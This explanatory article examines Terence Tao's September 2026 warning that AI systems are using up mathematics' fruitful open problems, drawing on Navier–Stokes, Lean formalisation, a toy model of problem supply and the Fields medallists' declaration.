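# Terence Tao's September 2026 warning that AI is using up mathematics' good open problems

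## What did Terence Tao say in September 2026?

On 8 September 2026 Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned that artificial intelligence was using up the good open problems of mathematics. An open problem is a precisely stated question that nobody has settled, and much of mathematical research consists of trying to settle such questions. Tao gave the warning in a thread of four posts on Mathstodon, a social media server for mathematicians. Hours earlier OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026), which the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, when it offered $1 million for a solution to each.

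Tao said that AI systems were using up the problems most worth working on without replacing them. He also criticized AI companies for hiding how they reach their solutions and where their systems fail. He feared that, as a result, mathematicians might stop telling one another what they are working on.

### Proofs, conjectures and proof checkers

A proof is a step-by-step argument from accepted facts to a new statement, so anyone who accepts the facts must accept the statement. For instance, the sum of two odd numbers is always even. Examples such as 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16 make this plausible, but there are infinitely many odd numbers, and no list of examples covers them all. A proof can cover them all because every odd number is one more than twice a whole number. Any two odd numbers can therefore be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2,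 which equals 2(a + b + 1) and is even because it is twice a whole number. The proof also shows why this happens. Each odd number has one left over when it is split into pairs, and the two leftovers make another pair.

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. Fermat's Last Theorem was a conjecture for about 350 years, until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. A single counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture.

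Most mathematicians write their proofs in ordinary prose mixed with equations, which leaves room for subtle mistakes. Tao thinks AI can make this worse by producing polished arguments that hide a weak step, as Nicholson reports in *Terence Tao* (2026), an article on OpenAI's forum. His remedy is software such as Lean, a programming language and proof checker that verifies every step. Rewriting a statement and its proof in such a language is called formalisation. In Lean the claim about odd numbers becomes, roughly, `Odd m → Odd n → Even (m + n)`, which means that if m and n are odd, then m + n is even. The proof has to supply the number a + b + 1, and Lean then confirms that doubling it gives m + n. Lean checks only the statement as typed, so a person still has to judge whether it means what its writer intended.

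This kind of checking helps explain why AI companies took such an interest in mathematics. In *Math 2.0*, his slides for a public lecture in October, Tao (2026) points out that mathematicians may disagree about which questions are interesting but broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof. Testing a proof doesn't require a laboratory, and an enormous amount of the research literature is available digitally. These conditions suit the methods used to train modern AI, and few other disciplines meet all of them.

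An agent is an AI model that works through many steps on its own, using tools and sometimes exchanging messages with other agents. An internal model is one that a company uses but has not released to the public. According to the mathematician Nestor Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, OpenAI got its Navier–Stokes result from an internal model, so outsiders could not rerun the work on the same system to see how it was done.

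### Tao's words and the headline's

Tao (2026) wrote at the start of the thread that the collection of good, fruitful open problems "is now being mined in a non ...", and that such problems could become scarce. He anticipated the objection that there are infinitely many questions to ask, and replied that a country surrounded by ocean can still have a critical shortage of drinking water.

His example of seawater is the 10^10^10th digit of pi, whose position takes about ten billion digits to write out. Nobody knows what the digit is, so the question is an open problem, and anyone can produce as many similar ones as they like. Most such questions, Tao wrote, show no sign of leading to further insights or connecting to other questions. Others are so easy, or so far beyond known techniques, that mathematicians would learn nothing from attempting them. Only fruitful problems, those likely to yield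 methods, connections and further questions as well as an answer, count as drinking water.

Further down, Tao complained about secrecy. He observed that no clear frontier separates the problems AI can solve from those it cannot, though he had no doubt that the harder sort still exist. He attributed this partly to how quickly the technology changes, but he also blamed "the refusal of AI companies to disclose their negative results" and their silence about the process that led to their solutions. Negative results are records of failed attempts, including the problems a system failed to solve. If companies published them, mathematicians would at least have a rough idea of which kinds of problems are still too hard for AI, and could look for their next problems among those.

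Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a daily blog, had quoted two passages from Tao's thread by the early hours of 9 September. The news site Decrypt reported the thread later that day, and its headline made the warning widely known with the phrase "faster than they can be replaced". That wording is Decrypt's, but it is a reasonable paraphrase of Tao's "non-renewable", since people use up a non-renewable resource faster than nature restores it. It is firmer than what Tao wrote, however. He called scarcity a "potential scenario", whereas the headline compares how fast AI solves good problems with how fast mathematicians find new ones. Tao gave no figure for either rate when he introduced the idea, so testing the headline would require finding both.

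When Tao complained about undisclosed methods, he wrote of "AI companies" in general and singled out neither OpenAI nor its rival Anthropic. People writing about him supplied the names. Marcus (2026), in *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, written on the evening of 8 September, said only that the thread "appears to allude" to the dispute over Navier–Stokes.

On the night of 7 September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, released a result on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, dates the release to the day before OpenAI's announcement. Along with the result, Buckmaster made serious allegations of misconduct against OpenAI, as Guillen recounts. So when Tao wrote the next day that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" could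 set off a massive AI effort to flatten it, most mathematicians must have known which episode he had in mind. His remark about rumour rests on a single, well-documented case, but his charge of secrecy covers a whole industry, and OpenAI's conduct alone could neither prove nor refute it.

### From evangelist to critic

Three months before the warning, Quanta Magazine published *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026). Tao won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2006, in part for a theorem about prime numbers that he proved with Ben Green. According to Quanta, his research has since ranged from the algorithms behind MRI scans to the Navier–Stokes equations. His standing alone would have drawn attention to a complaint about AI, but this one drew more because he had spent years arguing for computers in mathematics.

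As early as November 2014, on a panel of prize-winning mathematicians, Tao predicted projects with hundreds of collaborators and papers that software, instead of human referees, would check for errors. According to Quanta Magazine, his forecasts met with more disbelief than anything else the panel said. In February 2023 he was the lead organiser of a workshop on machine-assisted proofs at UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics. His article on the same subject opened the January 2025 issue of the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. Silicon Reckoner's *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs* connects that choice with the society's decision to make AI the official theme of its big annual meeting.

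By early 2026, Tao had also become an informal referee for AI companies' claims. Language models had begun to produce solutions to some of the Erdős problems, more than 1,000 questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was celebrating on social media. The Atlantic's *The Edge of Mathematics* attributed much of the excitement to Tao's role in judging whether the proofs were correct.

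Tao's opinion of the models had been improving. In September 2024, after trying an earlier OpenAI model on difficult problems, he compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". In March 2026, at a conference at the same UCLA institute, he called the current models "ready for primetime" because in mathematics and theoretical physics AI now "saves more time than it wastes". He was using them to search the literature, write code, run long routine calculations and find out with little effort whether an idea was worth pursuing, which let him try "crazier things". Nicholson, who reported both remarks, was writing for OpenAI's forum, where praise was welcome, but he also recorded Tao's reservations. Tao found the models useful as assistants but did not regard them as peers or a good source of deep original ideas.

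Tao sounded less enthusiastic about AI by July, when he spoke in Philadelphia at the International Congress of Mathematicians, the field's most important conference, held every four years. He asked the audience to assume that AI would soon perform a reasonable fraction of mathematical tasks successfully, and to consider what mathematicians wanted from their subject. He described 100,000-line proofs that nobody understands, perhaps not even the people who typed the prompts, and called current AI tools "very opaque about their process". The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* quotes him as saying that mathematicians should set the rules themselves and not leave that to "external actors".

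By mid-August Tao was describing a shift from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", for which the culture and infrastructure of mathematics were not ready. Proofs were arriving faster than experts or automated tools could check and absorb them. On 3 September, with Navier–Stokes still open, he thought it increasingly realistic that AI would solve the problem in a way that spoiled it as a source of further advances. Marcus dates two more posts to 7 September. In one, Tao distinguished solving puzzles from finding new insights, and the other was partly a plea for transparency. He posted the thread about drinking water the next day.

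Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, concluded that Tao's views had "radically shifted". Tao's mood had clearly changed, but his earlier statements show more continuity than Marcus suggested. Tao (2025) had already stressed how much methodology matters when AI companies report their own results in mathematics competitions, an early form of his complaint about secrecy. In posts from March 2026 or earlier, while still praising the tools, he compared AI to the car. Cars had ruined once-walkable neighbourhoods, he argued, and fixing this took urban planning and traffic law rather than faster or more efficient cars.

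Tao had already expressed the central idea of his September warning in March, when he told the conference at UCLA that choosing the right problem would be the scarce skill as AI made routine problem-solving easy. In September he called identifying a promising problem "the scarce and precious resource". In March this suggested a new and perhaps more interesting job for mathematicians, with more room for junior people to lead. By September he had seen well-funded companies rush to work on promising problems as soon as somebody identified them.

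The models had also changed since March, when Tao was praising an assistant that could search the literature and carry out long calculations. On 11 September, Tao and 24 other Fields Medallists issued a joint declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It opens with the observation that within a few months the models had improved enough to solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics.

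When he posted the slides of his October lecture, Tao criticised the "excessive emphasis" on having AI solve open problems automatically, but in the same sentence he looked forward to AI tools that sustain the mathematical community. He also told his audience in the slides that, despite the impression press releases give, most problems at the current frontier of mathematics remain unsolved, even where people have applied massive amounts of computing power to them.

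## How can good open problems run out?

It may seem odd to fear a shortage of problems when most of those at the frontier remain unsolved, as Tao himself said in October. But he was worried about how mathematicians find problems that deserve years of work, and a long list of unsolved ones doesn't settle that. Tao made his case in ordinary prose over four short posts. As a list of steps, it goes roughly like this:

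1. Anyone can pose infinitely many open problems, but few of them are fruitful.
2. Mathematicians find the fruitful ones by knowing the difficulty landscape of their field, which is their shared sense of which questions are easy, which are hard but within reach, and which are hopeless with known methods.
3. AI has flattened the difficulty landscape in many areas by solving problems that people had ranked far apart in difficulty.
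4. No new landscape has taken its place, because nobody can see a clear boundary between the problems AI can solve and those it cannot.
5. Finding a promising problem has therefore become the scarce step in research.

Decrypt's headline needs one more step, a claim about speed, which Tao implied but did not argue for separately.

### Seawater and drinking water

Record calculations of pi have reached hundreds of trillions of digits. A position in that range takes only 15 digits to write, while the one in Tao's example takes ten billion. To find the digit at position n, known methods need at least roughly n steps, and a 1 followed by 80 zeros is already about the number of atoms in the observable universe. So the problem is hopeless for now. The answer would also be useless, because knowing that the digit was a 7, for example, wouldn't make any other question easier.

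A different question about pi is whether all ten digits appear equally often in the long run. Nobody can settle this by calculating more digits, since a pattern that holds for the first trillion might fail later. A proof would have to explain why the digits behave as they do, and that explanation might well apply to other numbers, such as the square root of 2. Both questions are easy to state, but mathematicians would learn something only from answering the second.

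Good open problems can run short even though there are countless possible questions, because it takes work for mathematicians to find the ones that connect to anything else. Similarly, a country beside an ocean can run short of drinking water because removing the salt takes equipment and energy. Open problems in general are easy to find. Left to Solve, a website that invites people to set their AI agents to work on open problems, listed 57,410 of them in November 2026.

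The comparison is also less apt because solving a problem can produce several new ones, whereas drinking a glass of water only uses it up. In the past, much of a problem's fruitfulness came from the new problems it led to.

### What difficulty tells a mathematician

A supervisor choosing a doctoral student's thesis problem wants one that standard methods won't settle in a week. But if nobody has any idea how to begin, the student may have nothing to show after four years. The supervisor knows roughly where to look for a suitable problem because other people have tried nearby ones and described where they got stuck. When several good attempts fail at the same step, the field probably lacks an idea there, and a student who finds one will have learned something that others can use.

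An AI system that solves both the one-week exercise and the ten-year problem in an afternoon removes this guide. The supervisor can no longer assume that a problem experts failed to solve for a decade will stay unsolved until the student graduates. A solution without a record of failed attempts also does not show where the missing idea was.

New methods have made hard problems easy before, as in geometry with a straightedge (an unmarked ruler) and compass. Greek geometers could bisect any angle and construct a regular pentagon with these tools, but each construction took ingenuity, and nobody managed to construct a cube with twice the volume of a given one. In 1637 René Descartes published a way of turning geometry into algebra by giving every point coordinates and every curve an equation. The equation of a straight line involves only x and y, while that of a circle also involves their squares.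 Each new point in a construction is where two of these lines or circles cross, so its coordinates come from earlier ones by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and, at worst, a square root.

This made the field's problems more routine, because a geometer could now do a calculation instead of searching for a clever construction. It also showed that some lengths can't be constructed with the tools. A length's degree is the highest power of x in the simplest equation with whole-number coefficients that the length satisfies. Each square root in a construction can at most double the degree, so every constructible length has degree 1, 2, 4, 8 or some higher power of two. Doubling the volume of a cube with sides of length 1 requires a side of length x with x³ = 2. No simpler equation gives that length, so its degree is 3, which isn't a power of two, and the construction is impossible.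 Pierre Wantzel published this argument in 1837, with a similar one about dividing an angle into three equal parts.

From then on, a geometer could calculate the degree of a length and, if it was not a power of two, give up on constructing it. Since square roots are not enough to solve x³ = 2, the boundary also raised the question of which equations can be solved using cube roots, fifth roots and so on. Évariste Galois had worked out an answer before his death in 1832, and his ideas grew into group theory, now a central part of algebra. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) finds a similar pattern in several episodes from the history of mathematics, in which people reach an impasse and somebody breaks it by inventing a new formalism. An AI system that never reaches the impasse has less reason to invent a new formalism.

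The example also counts a little against Tao. Nobody could prove the limits of Descartes's method until Wantzel did, two centuries after Descartes's book. AI has been solving major open problems for less than a year, so it's early to conclude that its limits will stay unknown. But anyone could try Descartes's method, and it did not change while people studied it, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months and keep some private.

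### A model with numbers

A small model makes the headline's comparison of speeds exact. It is an illustration and not Tao's, and its numbers are invented. Let S be the stock of fruitful problems that mathematicians know about, g the number of new ones they find in a year, and s the number that people or machines solve in a year. Then

S next year = S this year + g − s.

Suppose that before AI there were 1,000 fruitful problems, and that mathematicians found 50 and solved 50 every year. The stock stays at 1,000, and an average problem waits 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 years for its solution. Now suppose AI triples the number solved to 150 a year. The remaining stock then depends on g, and the table shows it under three assumptions.

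| Years after the change | g stays at 50 | g falls by a fifth each year | Each solution leads to one new problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 800 | 790 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 600 | 548 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 400 | 284 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 200 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

With g fixed at 50, the stock shrinks by 100 a year and is gone after ten years. After that, mathematicians still find 50 fruitful problems a year, and AI solves all 50, as many as people solved before. But the 20-year wait, during which people used to try various approaches, prove partial results and train students, has disappeared. The headline would be accurate for the first ten years but not afterwards, because s could no longer exceed g.

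In the next column, g falls, on the assumption that people find many new questions while struggling with old ones, so fewer people at work means fewer discoveries. Mathematicians find 50 new problems in the first year, 40 in the next, then 32, and so on. The stock lasts a little over eight years, not much less than before. The bigger difference is that mathematicians will only ever find 250 new problems (50 + 40 + 32 + … = 50 ÷ 0.2). Together with the original 1,000, that makes 1,250 fruitful problems in total. The stock is literally "non-renewable" in this case, and AI's speed has little to do with it. Even if the number solved had stayed at 50 a year, the stock would have run out in about 25 years.

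In the last column, every solution leads to one new fruitful problem, so tripling s also triples g, and the stock never shrinks, however fast AI works. If every two solutions led to only one new problem, the original 1,000 would lead to 500 more, those to another 250, and the total would never pass 2,000.

So AI's speed alone can cause a temporary shortage, but whether the shortage becomes permanent depends on what happens to g. Tao's pessimism is justified only if AI's solutions lead to fewer new questions than human ones did, or if people who stop working on a problem also stop finding the problems that follow from it. There is some reason to expect this. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his congress lecture, Tao describes how solving a hard problem used to produce a new technique, a community of researchers around it, students trained in it and eventually textbooks.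 An AI's answer may not lead to any of these. This makes a fall in g plausible, but it doesn't establish whether g has fallen or by how much.

### Do the steps hold up?

Few people would dispute that most possible problems are worthless, but it is hard to tell in advance which ones are not. In 1816 Carl Friedrich Gauss, the leading mathematician of the age, said that Fermat's Last Theorem had little interest for him because he could easily write down many similar statements that nobody could prove or disprove. Tao's complaint about the digits of pi is much the same. Gauss turned out to be wrong about Fermat's theorem. Attempts to prove it helped to create algebraic number theory, and its eventual proof linked areas of mathematics that had seemed far apart. The problem became fruitful in part because people kept working on it. If that is common, whether a problem is good depends on what mathematicians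 do with it as well as on the problem itself.

Difficulty is also only one guide to a good problem. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for ‘Good’ Mathematics?*, Tao recalled that as a student he imagined a council of greybeards handing out problems. He was shocked to learn that no such authority existed, and that some mathematicians pursued applications, others beauty, and others whatever was hardest. Flattening the difficulty landscape hurts those who look for the hardest problems far more than those who begin with a question from physics. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, draws on a decade of conversations with biologists, physicists and computer scientists, and reports that biologists keep asking him questions that need new mathematics. For instance, attempts to understand how gene frequencies drift over time helped motivate new classes of random processes. Such questions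 keep arising even when AI solves the old ones, so g is unlikely to fall to zero.

In his essay, Tao mentions one controlled test of how well AI can solve research-level problems, the second batch of a project called First Proof. Mathematicians contributed ten problems whose solutions they knew but had never posted online. The organisers gave them to four AI systems, using models publicly available on 28 May 2026, and experts refereed the results. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. No system did so for the other three, so some research-level problems were still hard in May, at least for public models.

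Some open problems may never have been as hard as they looked. A problem can stay open for 50 years because it is deep, or because few people seriously tried to solve it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tests AI models on open Erdős problems, points out that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. In such cases AI corrects mathematicians' sense of which problems are hard and does not destroy it. This explanation was easier to accept in the spring. In May, after OpenAI had announced an AI disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about points exactly one unit apart, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) included a bet that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians would struggle to dismiss as easier than expected. AI then solved two Millennium Prize Problems that generations of mathematicians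 had worked on. It solved Navier–Stokes less than four months after the bet and, as *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) reports, had also solved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers, by November.

Tao's claim that AI has no visible boundary is the one most likely to go out of date. A boundary must exist, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent formal system rich enough to express arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Any machine that reasons within such a system is therefore unable to prove some statements. But mathematicians can't use his theorem to determine whether an AI system can solve a particular problem about fluids or prime numbers. They need to know what the systems have tried and failed to do.

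Outsiders have begun to collect this information. *FrontierMath Erdős* is a benchmark of 68 problems that were open in August 2026, so it can record failures as well as successes. *OEIS Open* (2026) does something similar with conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. It was designed to answer questions that company announcements don't, such as how often models succeed, what a solution costs and how models compare on the same problems. Left to Solve's Graveyard page lists every attempt that agents handed back, with the reason. These projects could give mathematicians a rough idea of what public models can do, but they can't show whether an internal model can already do more.

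If all this evidence eventually supports Tao on flattening and on the missing boundary, mathematicians would no longer be able to use difficulty to find good problems, but they may still have other ways to find them. His conclusion is therefore strongest in the parts of pure mathematics where people chose problems mainly because they were hard.

### The objection from infinity

Tao used his ocean analogy to answer the objection that there are infinitely many problems, and the model leads to the same answer. The stock shrinks whenever s is larger than g, even if infinitely many fruitful problems remain undiscovered, because a problem doesn't add to the stock until mathematicians find it.

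A more serious version of the objection rests on the idea that "within reach" is relative. Better methods make exercises trivial, but they also make some hopeless problems merely hard, so the useful band of difficulty moves outward without narrowing. Tao accepted much of this in October, when he told his audience that the difficulty of problems has no upper limit and that the frontiers of mathematics will therefore always expand. Perhaps AI adds as much to S at the hard end as it removes at the easy end.

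Tao's answer has to be that mathematicians can't see where the band has moved to. A supervisor who knew that AI could solve one class of equations but not the next could send a student to work on the next. Without that knowledge, the student may spend two years on a problem that somebody's AI agents will solve over a weekend. Tao's argument depends most on mathematicians not knowing where this boundary lies. If they knew, the more serious version of the objection would largely succeed, and AI would resemble Descartes's algebra on a larger scale. Tao's forecast therefore depends on how companies behave and how fast models change, as well as on the nature of mathematics. A change in either of the first two could make it less gloomy.

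Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, raised a different objection a few weeks before Tao's warning. He argues that the real product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems, proofs and refutations, the part that can be counted, were always a residue of the work. He considers anxiety about machines producing them legitimate but "attached to the wrong loss". He disagrees with Tao less than it sounds, because Tao values fruitful problems for the understanding people gain by working on them. But his objection is a fair warning about the model, which would count a problem that changed a whole field the same as one that produced a single paper.

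### Why nobody has the numbers

Testing the headline would require values of S, g and s for real mathematics, but the available lists measure something else. The Erdős problems are the best documented. According to the Michigan Institute for Computational Discovery and Engineering's *Scientific Challenge Atlas*, the online database of these problems listed 1,217 on 24 July 2026 and marked 555 as solved, which leaves 662. *FrontierMath Erdős* counted 652 open problems there in August. The difference could mean that people and machines solved ten problems in a few weeks, or that the two counts treat partly settled problems differently.

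Neither number is an estimate of S, because many Erdős problems are minor. One of the people behind *FrontierMath Erdős* chose its 68 problems from the 652 for their interest and difficulty, but one expert's choice of test questions is not a full count of fruitful problems. The database is even less useful for estimating g, because Erdős died in 1996 and the list grows only when somebody finds another of his questions in an old paper.

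ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) attempts to rank problems from all of mathematics by importance. Language models compare the problems in pairs, and a statistical model turns their judgements into a ranking. The site states that the ranking is not an expert consensus. Its definition of importance includes fame, but a famous problem isn't necessarily fruitful. The list always has 500 places, so its length doesn't show how many important problems there are.

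Solved problems should be easier to count. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of research papers, found 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. Of these, 103 remained open and 93 were partly resolved, so at most 521 describe a full solution. The review leaves out problems solved without AI, so it can't give a total for mathematics as a whole. The number of papers is also a poor measure of the number of problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) mentions an OpenAI release of 722 papers that addressed only 372 open problems.

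People may disagree about who or what deserves credit for even a single solution. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used to credit AI in its *Open Problems* benchmark only when AI had worked entirely on its own, and otherwise credited humans. On 16 September 2026 it added the label "human + AI", after several cases in which people had directed the work but would probably not have succeeded without AI. Who gets the credit doesn't affect the total s, but anyone who wants to know how much of the increase is due to AI has to decide how to count these cases.

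The hardest number to find is g, because no list records when mathematicians pose new problems and which of them later prove fruitful. According to a comment in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the importance of a solution may take years or decades to become evident, and the same must be true of a question. A count made in 2027 of the fruitful problems from 2026 would therefore rest on first impressions.

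A yearly survey could still do better than the existing lists. The organisers would ask specialists in each field which open problems they would give to a good doctoral student, and the length of the combined list would be a rough estimate of S. A year later, the same people would add new problems and cross out those that had been solved or that they no longer thought suitable. The number of problems added would give g, and the number solved would give s. The survey would need to count separately the problems people dropped because they expected AI to solve them soon, since these would show the flattening Tao described before any count of solutions did.

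The ages of solved problems offer another test of whether AI is running down an old stock. If it is, AI should first solve many problems that have been open for decades, and then more and more that are only a few months old. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* already gives the year each problem was first posed, where that year could be found. A complete list of solved problems, updated every year, could show the shift, but the review's table includes only the 50 oldest.

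## What is lost when an answer comes without an explanation?

Mathematicians have long treated a solved problem as a sign of how well people understand the subject, which is harder to measure. Even a complete list of solved problems would record Navier–Stokes as one more solution and leave out what anybody learned from it. Tao's warning depends on that learning, because if mathematicians wanted only answers, they could be glad to see AI solve the open problems.

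### A sign that worked while proofs were scarce

An answer can be correct without explaining anything. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about triples of whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². The question was how far the whole numbers can be coloured, each either red or blue, without giving all three members of any such triple the same colour. It can be done up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. To prove that 7,825 is impossible, they used a supercomputer to split the problem into a vast number of cases and rule out every one, which produced a file of about 200 terabytes. Nobody can learn from that file why the colouring first fails at 7,825 rather than at 5,000 or a million.

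Proofs like this used to be rare. Proving a deep theorem usually required a new idea, so the theorem was good evidence of one, and universities and prize committees could reward theorems without measuring understanding directly. Similarly, a good take-home essay used to show that the pupil had read the book, but it is much weaker evidence now that a chatbot can write one.

The mathematician Bryna Kra made this argument in an essay on Tao's blog on 13 September. *Illustration beyond Proof* (Stange and Harriss, 2026) summarises it as the claim that deep theorems, being scarce and difficult, were a reliable sign of deep thought until AI ended the scarcity. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) reports hearing the same sentiment throughout the mathematical community. He also warns that people outside the profession who think mathematicians exist to produce proofs will conclude that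 a machine that produces proofs has made mathematicians obsolete.

In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a talk on the shift from proof scarcity to proof abundance, Tao compared mathematics with genetics, where data was scarce until gene sequencing made it abundant. The comparison is hopeful, since few geneticists would want to go back. But geneticists wanted the data for further work, and a proof that nobody has understood is of limited use for that, because other people can rely on the theorem without being able to reuse the method.

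A theorem can be worth a lot even without an explanation, because mathematicians can rely on it in other work. For more than a century they have proved results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of these became unconditional theorems in November, when Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that he posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians can use the result without reading the Lean code, but the proof offers much less to anyone who hoped it would show why the prime numbers behave as they do.

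Engineers and physicists wait for new theorems to reach textbooks rather than searching recent journals, Tao said in his July lecture, according to the Simons Foundation. Much of AI's success in mathematics also comes from centuries of textbook definitions. Mathematicians had never paid much attention to the process behind a result, because nobody could get the result without it. That worked, in his words, "until we figured out a way to automate outcomes without process".

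Some mathematicians think the profession should never have relied on theorems so heavily. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, contrasts "official math", a formal system for deriving theorems, with the "secret math" of intuition that people actually practise. He always knew that the public saw only the first, but he never expected the misunderstanding to threaten the discipline. Collas writes that AI did not create the confusion between theorems and understanding but "called a bluff long on the books". Matilde Marcolli, whom Stange and Harriss also summarise, regards the prestige of big theorems as a value system that mathematicians chose and could change. If these critics are right, AI has exposed a bad habit, and the profession can recover by rewarding something else. Tao's worry about using up good open problems would remain, because mathematicians also develop understanding by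 working on them.

### Navier–Stokes as the example

On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao posted a six-part thread on how AI could harm a field by solving its main problem. His examples were the Navier–Stokes problem and the corresponding problem for the Euler equations. He conceded that the answer would have little direct physical use. Engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids, and they know from experience where the simulations work. A proof that the equations can break down, or that they never do, would interest them but would not change how anyone models the weather or the climate.

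The problem was valuable for the methods people would have to invent to solve it. Buckmaster, who was working on it with Alpöge, told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that he hoped for "a new toolkit to understand complicated solutions to fluids". Such a toolkit might eventually improve models of turbulence and of the lift on an aircraft wing. These improvements would come from the methods rather than from knowing that a singularity can occur, which fits Tao's point about physical use.

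Until recently, Tao wrote, Navier–Stokes had been on course to be one of the best examples of people and AI working together, with AI helping to solve the problem and to prepare the next round of progress. He now saw a growing chance that a mostly AI-generated solution would appear in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". According to the summary of the fifth post in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), this could happen if a company ran the whole search internally with enormous computing power and kept the process out of public view. The problem would then be technically solved, but mathematics would gain almost nothing.

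OpenAI's effort came close to this description. According to NPR, some 10,000 agents using an internal model worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. The timing is less surprising than it looks, because OpenAI had heard rumours of a solution by 1 September, and Tao may have heard them too. But the company published more than Tao's scenario might suggest. With *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it released both a written proof and a Lean formalisation, so mathematicians could study the argument even though they did not know how the agents had found it.

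*OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a warning Tao gave the weekend before the announcement about the "indiscriminate strip-mining of open problems for solutions". He feared it could destroy the ecosystem that produces new techniques, new problems and new mathematicians. He also compared it to looting an archaeological site with excavators. Looters take a pot without recording where it lay or what lay beside it, so the information archaeologists would learn from is lost. The equivalent loss in mathematics would be the failed attempts and the reasons for trying a method. Tao observed that AI models sometimes apply an idea from one area to a problem in a seemingly unrelated one without making clear what suggested the connection.

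The comparison with looting goes a little too far, because mathematicians can return to a theorem after it is proved, and a later proof is sometimes more interesting than the first. In 1896, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, with methods from the calculus of complex numbers. Half a century later, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found a proof that avoided those methods. The new proof surprised many experts and helped Selberg win a Fields Medal. But somebody has to be willing to spend years on a question whose answer is already known, and Tao thinks the emphasis on answers discourages people from doing so.

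### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists issued a declaration calling the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians "severely misaligned". They write that the companies use problems as a benchmark, while for mathematicians solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In their account, famous problems have served as landmarks because a solution was a sure sign of new methods, which other people would then discuss and simplify until a student could learn them. They warn that the mass production of true-or-false verdicts could destroy fertile ground.

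The signatories complain more specifically that when companies rush to announce a solution, nobody has time to write it up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite the earlier work behind them. They say this raises serious questions of attribution and plagiarism. Buckmaster told NPR that OpenAI's decision to rush out an answer had forced him to publish preliminary results, written with heavy use of AI, that he was not happy with. He thought the introduction, at least, contained all the key ideas. Some of the loss therefore comes from racing and would occur even if people did all the mathematics.

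The declaration also notes that supervisors often suggest problems mainly to develop a student's skills, so the answer may be the least important outcome. If AI solves a student's thesis problem halfway through the work, the student loses a chance to learn how to do research, even if others benefit from the theorem.

The signatories ask for surprisingly little. They say that mathematicians, AI companies and society at large must address these issues urgently, and that the outcome will depend largely on the people who control the technology. But they don't ask companies to stop working on open problems, delay announcing solutions or publish particular records, and they accept that AI could enhance and speed up genuine mathematical study. Tao regretted that there had been no time for wider consultation, and the group invited other people to sign. The 25 signatories' willingness to call theorems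 a proxy matters because few people have gained more from the profession's habit of rewarding theorems. But their authority isn't evidence of how much harm AI has done, and on that point the declaration mostly describes what "could" happen.

Ten days later, OpenAI created an independent mathematics advisory group, which NPR describes as a response. The group is meant to help review and spread new results, and its members include Martin Hairer, who had signed the declaration. OpenAI said the group would not advise the company on how fast to proceed.

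### Answers and solutions

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further than the medallists and deny that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In their terms, OpenAI produced an answer, but a solution also needs a proof that human mathematicians can understand and use. They call a proof logical if a machine could check every step, as it can in a Lean formalisation, and intelligible if it lets people grasp why the statement is true, explain it to other experts and connect it with what they already know.

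The two notions of proof used to go together because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first understanding its main ideas. Checking the logic was therefore mostly a way of testing an argument that people already understood. AI can now produce the logical proof without the understanding. De Toffoli and Duede don't treat this as an objection to Lean, because insight without a complete proof is just as serious a failure. They recall that William Thurston had a major insight about three-dimensional spaces but published incomplete proofs, which critics said could become a "roadblock" for others in the field.

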